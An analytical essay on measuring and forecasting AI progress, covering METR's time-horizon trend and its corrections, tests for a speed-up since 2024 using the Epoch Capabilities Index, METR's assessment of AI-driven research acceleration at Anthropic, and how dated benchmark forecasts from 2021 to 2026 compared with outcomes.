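ErnestScribbler's robustness check allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider but hardly changed the doubling time. The increase is small given how much people differ in speed, but random errors partly cancel over many tasks.

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. If the people METR timed were all unusually slow or all unusually fast, by as much as individuals typically differ, every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Barry's estimate of the spread between people corresponds to a similar factor, 2.2. The doubling time would hardly change, because all the points on METR's chart would shift by the same factor.

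The known corrections also change the estimates in opposite directions. Barry's corrections mostly shorten the longest horizons, reducing Opus 4.6's by 25 to 40% under the standard curve. Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, lengthens horizons by a similar percentage. Nobody has combined the two, and they may not cancel out. Together they make it hard to defend any figure for Opus 4.6 more precise than "somewhere between five hours and a day", and the choice of tasks adds further uncertainty.

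Correcting for noisy times lowers Opus 4.6's horizon, the final point in the trend, by two thirds of a doubling and barely changes those of earlier models. This has little effect on a trend measured from 2019, but it would noticeably lengthen a doubling time measured over the last year or so.

### METR's suite of November 2026

Fixing saturation requires harder tasks, which METR introduced on 20 November 2026. The suite described by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than any in the old suite, as well as more open-ended work.

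Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the roughly four months that METR had found for recent models on the old suite. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the first rate and eightfold at the second. This 25% difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single horizon. More importantly, the trend continued past the limit of the old suite, so the suite had lacked tasks hard enough to measure the full ability of the early 2026 models.

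METR's post includes robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon, but longer tasks bring some difficulties that better statistics can't remove. One is the time needed to measure how long people take. The current horizon is about one working week. If it grows ten-fold a year, a suite that lasts a year needs tasks of about ten working weeks, or 400 hours. Having three people complete one such task would take 1,200 hours. Two tasks would take nearly as many hours as all the 800 or more human attempts behind METR's original paper. If METR relies on estimates instead, a fifth of them will be wrong by more than a factor of four, judging by the old suite.

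Scoring is another difficulty. The old tasks had automatic checks, and developers can use the same kind of check to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The horizon could grow faster on work that software can grade than on other work. Newsroom America reports failed attempts at designing evaluations, and also that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will change society gradually, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

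It is also unclear what counts as a very long task. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that most software projects lasting months are more like that set of problems than they look, since teams routinely divide them into parts of a few weeks. If the division were perfect, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the parts. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months.

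One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one programmer a year, but a well-organized team three weeks, would count as a three-week task.

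## Testing whether progress has sped up, 2024 to 2026

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 on, but roughly every four months among models released since 2024. Progress may have sped up, but any noisy straight trend contains stretches that look steeper than the rest, and a forecaster who extends one of them will overestimate future progress. The usual way to distinguish a real speedup from noise is to compare how well the data fit a single line and two lines with different slopes.

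### Two lines joined at a breakpoint

The simplest model of a speed-up is

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ).

Here y is the score on a scale where the old trend is straight, t is the release date, and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so c is zero if the trend did not change. If the forecaster knows τ in advance, they can estimate a, b and c by least squares. The change is significant at the 5% level if the estimate of c is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 2.3 with twelve points.

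The test is weak when few models are newer than the breakpoint. For example, if twelve hypothetical models are released three months apart and the breakpoint is at the ninth, three models are newer. The standard error of c is then more than five times that of the slope of a single line fitted to all twelve.

The last model strongly affects the result. Suppose the true horizon doubles every seven months throughout, and every measurement is exact except the last, which is too high by a factor of two (a normal error for METR's newest models). The fitted doubling time would then be 7.3 months before the breakpoint and 4.4 months after it. Charts of record scores favor models that scored high by luck, so the last measurement is more likely to be too high than too low.

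### Choosing the date after seeing the data

Forecasters seldom know τ in advance. They test for a change where the chart seems to bend, which is where noise looks most like a change. If they search the middle 70% of the series and keep the best breakpoint, they will get a "significant" result in nearly 20% of cases where the slope never changed. To keep false alarms at 5%, they have to raise the cutoff from 1.96 to about 2.5 standard errors. Both figures come from a standard approximation that assumes evenly spaced points and a known noise level.

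The econometrician Donald Andrews published a general theory of such tests in 1993. His method takes the largest test statistic over all candidate dates and compares it with the distribution of that maximum, not with the distribution for a single date. For a sudden shift in one coefficient of a long series without a trend, the cutoff rises to nearly 3. This cutoff is higher than the one for joined lines because test results at neighboring dates are less similar, so the search is more likely to find a large statistic by chance.

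These cutoffs assume long series. With only a dozen models, a forecaster can instead simulate thousands of series from a single straight line, using the real release dates and a realistic noise level, and search each one for a break in the same way. If 15% of them contain a break as convincing as the one in the actual data, the evidence for a change is weak. The forecaster can also choose the break date based on an outside event, such as the release of a new kind of model. This avoids the search only if the forecaster would have picked the same event without having seen the scores.

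### A second series

A change of slope is more credible if it also appears in other data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says it combines nearly 40 benchmarks. The index applies an item response model to whole benchmarks, predicting that an AI model of capability C will score σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D and steepness α.

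Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through a model tested on both. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, model B scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard one. B's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. A and C match those two difficulties, so C is 4 units above A. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

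Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this growth sped up by 90%, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024.

The slope before 2024 is poorly known. In Epoch AI's table of scores, DeepMind's Gopher has 104.0 in December 2021, GPT-3.5 has 118.6 in March 2022, and GPT-4 Turbo has 127.3 in April 2024. The record rose by 10 points a year until April 2024 if measured from Gopher, but by only 4 if measured from GPT-3.5. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023. From April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose by about 17 points a year. This is faster than either earlier rate, but the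 speed-up could be less than twofold (measured from Gopher) or about fourfold (measured from GPT-3.5).

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a speed-up by comparing how well different curves predicted later scores, rather than by testing for statistical significance. For each of four measures, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data, predicted the later scores, then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. The first fits used as few as four or five points. The researchers decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

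| Measure | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Strong |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Strong |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Strong |
| Index from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code | None |

On the first three measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Elsewhere, Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the tests don't establish a precise growth rate.

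This is better evidence than a break fitted to the whole series, because the researchers tested each curve on scores they had not used to fit it. The results also held when they changed which models they counted, and when they filled the gaps between releases to keep a burst of releases from looking like a burst of progress. However, successive six-month windows overlap, so one unusually strong model can affect several of them. The researchers checked how easily dropping some of the data would change which curve predicted best, but they call this check approximate, not a formal test. Five of the eight curves could only accelerate, so the comparison was better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown.

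The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, puts the break in the time horizons at February or March 2024, about half a year before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend. Epoch AI dates the same break to October 2024, seven or eight months later, so the data determine the date only loosely. The change may also have been gradual. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that its method for detecting accelerations considers only one breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

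### Shared benchmarks and the choice of scale

The three measures that sped up are not independent evidence, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where work can be checked automatically and so suits reinforcement learning. Benchmark designers also choose questions that are difficult but not impossible for current models. If benchmark designers and AI developers both turned to the same skills in 2024, scores would rise faster on all three measures even if other abilities improved at the old pace.

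The WeirdML results are consistent with this explanation. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its statistical test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The index corrects for differences in difficulty and steepness between benchmarks, but it assumes that they all follow the same logistic shape. Under that assumption, going from 50% to 73% always represents the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88% on the same benchmark. If newer benchmarks depart from that shape in the same direction, the departure will appear in the index as faster or slower progress.

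Whether progress has sped up also depends on the vertical scale. Any score that rises without pause can be put on a scale where progress is perfectly steady, by replacing each score with the date when the best model reached it. For time horizons, a break in the logarithmic trend is a departure from exponential growth in hours, and exponential growth may not be the natural baseline for capability.

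Progress can also be measured by pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows Anthropic's pretraining loss over time alongside the company's trend on a capability index. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a speed-up caused by better reinforcement learning would show up in the index but not in the loss.

Comparing two developers over the same range of scores avoids this problem. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 in August 2024, and o1 scored 142 in December, a little over four months later. Anthropic's best model took eight months to go from 130 to 142. Stretching the scale changes both gains in almost the same way, so OpenAI was faster over that range on any reasonable scale. The exact ratio is uncertain because of the errors in single scores.

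### Which models count

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* shows how the choice of models can hide a change in a trend's slope. Its projection to 2030 uses only the 10 of METR's 32 models that have "gpt" in their names, which excludes OpenAI's own o1 and o3. Five of the ten are versions of GPT-4 released by May 2024, and the next ones came out in August 2025, so the fit includes no models from the fifteen months in between, when the faster trend was emerging.

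The fitted doubling time is about seven months. If it were four months, growth from November 2025 to the end of 2030 would be about 90 times larger. The paper also describes the result as AI 200 times more capable than GPT-5, which assumes that doubling the length of a task doubles capability.

Pooling data from several developers can have the opposite effect and show a speed-up that no single developer had. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate would rise even if neither company's did.

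### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 the dispute turned to a second possible break in the trend, this time at a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, hiring and AI use. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI, and AECI includes unreleased models. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

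| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (roughly 1.3 to 3) |

The last range is a judgement about capabilities on well-specified tasks, not a confidence interval. The second row shows that some defensible analyses find hardly any speed-up. METR says the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

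Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the AECI trend but not most of the reasons behind METR's conclusion.

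The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. The measurements are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the AECI interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above the threshold.

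### A faster slope or a single jump

Part of the apparent speed-up may be a one-time jump. Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, belonged to a new tier of models above Anthropic's Opus line. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of its scores, suggests Anthropic may have used more training compute than its past trend would predict. If so, progress could return to a slower pace with later models.

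dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, gave 1.69. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than 2 points. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models, in which case the new side of the break has fewer independent points than it seems to.

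METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is evidence that compute did not cause a lasting change in slope, but dprkay was unsure whether it also rules out a single jump.

One can also accept the faster slope but dispute what it means. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short notes begun in 2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by separating the ECI trend by company. The 2024 break comes mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup may reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

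Epoch AI's table supports the first half of this account. OpenAI's models gained 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and 15 from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's gained 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. These slopes use only the end points, and the early scores are uncertain, but the contrast is large. If nostalgebraist is also right about the cause, Anthropic's speed-up is real but gives no reason to expect another one.

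### What Cotra's extrapolation assumes

METR thinks most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, is due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from this that superintelligence could arrive within a year. She did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's first assumption is that capability grows through two factors multiplied together, training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before for the total growth rate to double. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, because one unit of growth from each made two, and a total of four now needs three from algorithms. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range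 of 2 to 3.

She then assumes that algorithmic progress grows as the square root of researchers' labor multiplied by compute for experiments. With experimental compute on its old path, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times. Since new ideas get harder to find, she raises her guess for the current increase in labor to about 10 times, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Finally, she assumes that the speed-up compounds, as better models accelerate the research that produces still better ones.

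Errors in the initial estimate grow at each step of this calculation. If algorithms supplied half of past progress, an overall speed-up of r requires algorithms to improve 2r − 1 times as fast, and labor to rise by the square of that factor. METR's judgement of roughly 1.3 to 3 therefore implies a labor increase of 2.6 to 25 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The chain also depends on experimental compute not having grown unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In Cotra's square-root model, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times the labor if experimental compute stays on its old path, but only three times the labor if that compute is also three times as high. Using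 somewhat different weights, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's statement about training compute does not resolve this, because experimental compute is a separate input.

Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools rose about tenfold within a few months of 2026 and that lines of code per person also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If AI had multiplied research output at Anthropic, one might expect a clearer effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good.

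Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks that a twofold speed-up from extra labor rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute must hold research back. But a shortage could still slow research later, so he considers runaway compounding more likely than before but far from inevitable.

### The case for a real speed-up

The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 no longer depends on the few models that first suggested it. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, they would have reached about three hours by February 2026, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. Even Barry's lowest corrected figure for that model is well above this, at just over five hours. Later models continued the faster trend, with a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's new suite. A speed-up that appeared by chance would probably have disappeared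 as more models were added.

The best public evidence for the second break comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos with no change of slope afterwards. He argues that the internal models rule this out, and notes that the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so at least one informed observer did not expect a result this large. The METR staff who saw the redacted evidence still judged a doubling likely, though outsiders can't check how much weight that evidence deserves.

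One newer measurement has appeared since the assessment. In December 2026, Seth Lifland noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) that Kaplan's article mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. That gap represents about three months of progress at the recent pace of about 29 points a year, or nearly six months at half that pace. Fable 5.2 had come out less than four weeks earlier, so the new score fits the faster trend more easily. However, comparing an unreleased model with a released one exaggerates the pace, because Anthropic had Fable 5.2 before the public did.

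## Forecasts compared with outcomes, 2021 to 2026

A forecast needs a date before anyone can score it, and a range makes the score far more informative. An outcome at the forecast's 60th percentile and one beyond its 99th both show that the forecast was too low, but only the second is a serious error. Few dated forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 came straight from a fitted curve. Most came from people who looked at a trend and then chose the numbers themselves, so the errors come partly from the trend and partly from judgement.

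### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of contest problems that are not multiple choice. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first-year forecasts with the results.

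| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The other two results were somewhat unlikely under those distributions, but within the plausible range.

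The forecasters had very little data on MATH; a commenter recalled that only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had published results. The record in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecast for 2025 was just over 50%. That is a gain of about 2.6 logits in four years, but the record rose by that much in the first year. On a logit scale, the 12.7% forecast for 2022 lies close to the straight line between the 2021 record and the 2025 forecast. The forecasts therefore amount to a logistic curve with steady progress, though the forecasters may never have drawn that line.

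The gains also came in one step, when Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts fell due. Had the deadline been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A smooth curve poorly describes a record that stays flat for a year and then jumps, and a forecaster who expects such jumps needs a very wide range. The same commenter suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks moved soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

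Hypermind's software capped the width of forecasters' ranges, which made them narrower than some forecasters wanted. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, worked without a cap and gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would pass 50% by 2026.

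Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too optimistic, so he would have done worse. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed MMLU by a wide margin. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

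The forecaster listed ways scores might improve, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how many points each could add, instead of simply extending the curve. Most of these improvements happened, but he forgot that larger models would also be trained on more text. He acknowledges that two good forecasts are not much of a track record.

In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) first gave 55% as the 95th percentile of their forecast for the 2024 MATH score, apparently because they had not taken Minerva into account. The score passed 55% a year early.

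### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 hours as the 80th. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra explains that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and that continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because the recent pace might have been faster.

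Opus 4.5 came out 13 months before the end of 2026, so each of her numbers implies a doubling time.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| 15 hours (20th percentile) | 7.9 months |
| 24 hours (median) | 5.6 months |
| 40 hours (80th percentile) | 4.3 months |
| 100 hours (her guess in March) | 3.0 months |

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every 135 days, they would have reached 37 hours, which was close to Cotra's 80th percentile, so she was giving only a little more than a 20% chance that progress would be as fast as it had been in 2025.

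Her median of 24 hours is a compromise between two slopes. A doubling time of seven months gives 17 hours for the end of the year, and one of 135 days gives 37 hours. Her median is slightly less than halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. This makes sense if the slope has been constant and both figures are noisy estimates of it, because the longer series gives the more precise estimate. If the slope changed in 2024, the older models mostly reflect a trend that has ended, and including them lowers the forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the slope changed should expect an outcome near 17 or near 37 hours, with a wide error around each, and a median that depends mainly on how probable a change is.

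Five weeks after the forecast, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours after correction. This could not show whether the slow or the fast trend was right, because Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that point the slow trend gives 6.2 hours and the fast one 7.1, and both fall within METR's interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. The measurement did raise the starting point for the rest of the year's growth. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally. She also pointed to agents that had written a browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months, and in March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

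Cotra's March guess now looks further off than the January forecast it replaced. METR's November figure of about 40 hours, a working week, equals her 80th percentile from January. Her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5, unless METR reports a much longer horizon before the year ends. Neither error is large compared with the uncertainty in the measurement because, as Faisal notes, most human times in the new suite are estimates.

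Going from 12 hours to 100 in the remaining 11 months required doubling every three and a half months, slightly faster than even the new suite's 3.6 months. The 12-hour starting point was also a record, and record estimates tend to be too high. Starting from Barry's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 on all tasks, just under seven hours, and doubling every four months gives about 45 hours.

Cotra made a second forecast on the same day, with a simpler method. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 and had recently grown by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly one more year of growth at that rate. Lee reports a record of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The slope from before April 2024, about 8 points a year, would have given 162, slightly further from the record than Cotra's forecast.

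The same was true of a curve fitted to the time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on METR's larger suite, estimated growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a time horizon of 48 hours for November 2026, close to a working week. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That prediction was a judgement, and METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

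### Time horizons estimated from other benchmarks

METR takes weeks to test a model, so in February 2026 a blogger tried to predict the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from their scores on other tests. The blogger added four newer benchmarks to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and refitted the item response model to ten benchmarks. The blogger then fitted a line between estimated capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using eight models from 2025 and giving more weight to the newer ones.

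The two new models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. But Opus had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that was the hardest benchmark according to the fit, so its fitted horizon was much longer than the blogger's followers expected. Their average guesses were 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex. The blogger suspected that each company had published its most flattering scores, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

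Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. After a refit, Gemini led with 11 hours, and Codex was slightly ahead of Opus.

One model could change so much because the fit uses every model's scores to estimate how hard each test is. Gemini also did well on ARC-AGI-2, which lowered the benchmark's estimated difficulty, so Opus's high score there counted for less. Opus had only four scores, too few to keep its capability estimate stable. Log horizon was linear in capability, so each shift in capability became a percentage change in hours.

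METR's corrected figure for Opus was 12 hours, and Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis* gives about 6.5 hours for Codex. The first fit had correctly ranked Opus above Codex, but the refit with more data reversed that order. This is weak evidence against the method, because METR's interval for Opus also includes 6.5 hours. The blogger's adjusted guesses were within a factor of 1.4 of the later figures, which is close given the width of METR's error bars.

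### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 70%

Cotra and the blogger had a rising series to extrapolate from, but ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) introduced a benchmark that had none. It consists of hundreds of small turn-based games with no instructions, so an agent has to find out by trial how each game works and what counts as winning. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%.

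Scores that close to zero don't determine even the starting point of a curve. Scores of 0.1% and 0.9% look nearly the same on a chart, but they are 2.2 logits apart, about as far apart as 25% and 75%. Every model still scored near zero, so there was no slope to estimate either. Forecasters had to rely on how quickly models had mastered earlier benchmarks, or on guesses about what developers would do next.

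In the spring, traders on Manifold, a site for betting with play money, gave a 15% chance of a verified score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before July 2026, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027 (*When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the traders' median date was about right. Their forecast was not confident, though. The 52% probability has a Brier score of 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

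Traders thought it much less likely that a model would match people within the year. Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* shows a 16% chance, and one trader put it below 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a score of 99.9%, and ARC Prize verified 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, the same model scores 30 points below the human baseline, so whether the 16% was a bad forecast depends on whether the adapted setup counts.

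ARC Prize also made the scoring more generous in April and updated the human baseline, so part of the rise since March may come from the new rules. The score rose from 1% to 70.3% in eight months, a gain of about 5.5 logits, which is twice what MATH gained in the year its progress surprised forecasters.

### Two scored surveys

In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI describes, 421 people forecast end-of-year scores, and some also gave 80% intervals.

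| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On average, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. That is encouraging, but all the intervals for a benchmark are compared with the same outcome, so the nearly 700 intervals amount to five tests.

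The survey's best result, on FrontierMath, was partly luck, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because some respondents expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores and some did not extrapolate the existing trend. The worst forecast was for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which respondents expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting value from August 2024, which was already out of date.

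These respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys a broader group, including scientists and economists, and its forecasts of test scores have been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

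Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon, collected between 20 April and 11 May. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the long-run pace METR reported in 2025. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. The experts may not have calculated this, but their median fits the same slow trend that made Cotra's forecast too low.

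### Which way the misses lean

Professional forecasters and broad expert panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. People who work on AI forecasting have both overestimated and underestimated it. In August 2025, when GPT-5's time horizon had just been measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for progress fast enough that horizons would already be at eight hours. AI 2027 predicted that benchmark scores would rise faster in 2025 than they did. The S-curve fitted to METR's data in early 2026 had a ceiling that new models passed within weeks. Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025, then underestimated the time horizon in January 2026 and probably overestimated it in March.

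Forecasts were more often too slow than too fast, and the slow ones also missed by more, because a record score can't fall. If no better model had appeared by June 2022, the MATH forecast would have been 6 points too high, but Minerva's score left it 38 points too low. Even a forecaster whose medians are too high as often as too low will therefore make larger errors on the low side, at least while scores are far from the ceiling. Comparing forecasts by the percentile at which each outcome fell is fairer than comparing their errors in points.

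Scoring forecasts before their target dates also introduces a bias. A model can exceed a December forecast in February, but nobody can confirm a shortfall until December. The surprises people write about mid-year are therefore mostly forecasts that were too low. Cotra's post on her January forecast appeared ten months early, when the forecast looked badly wrong, though it looked reasonable by November.

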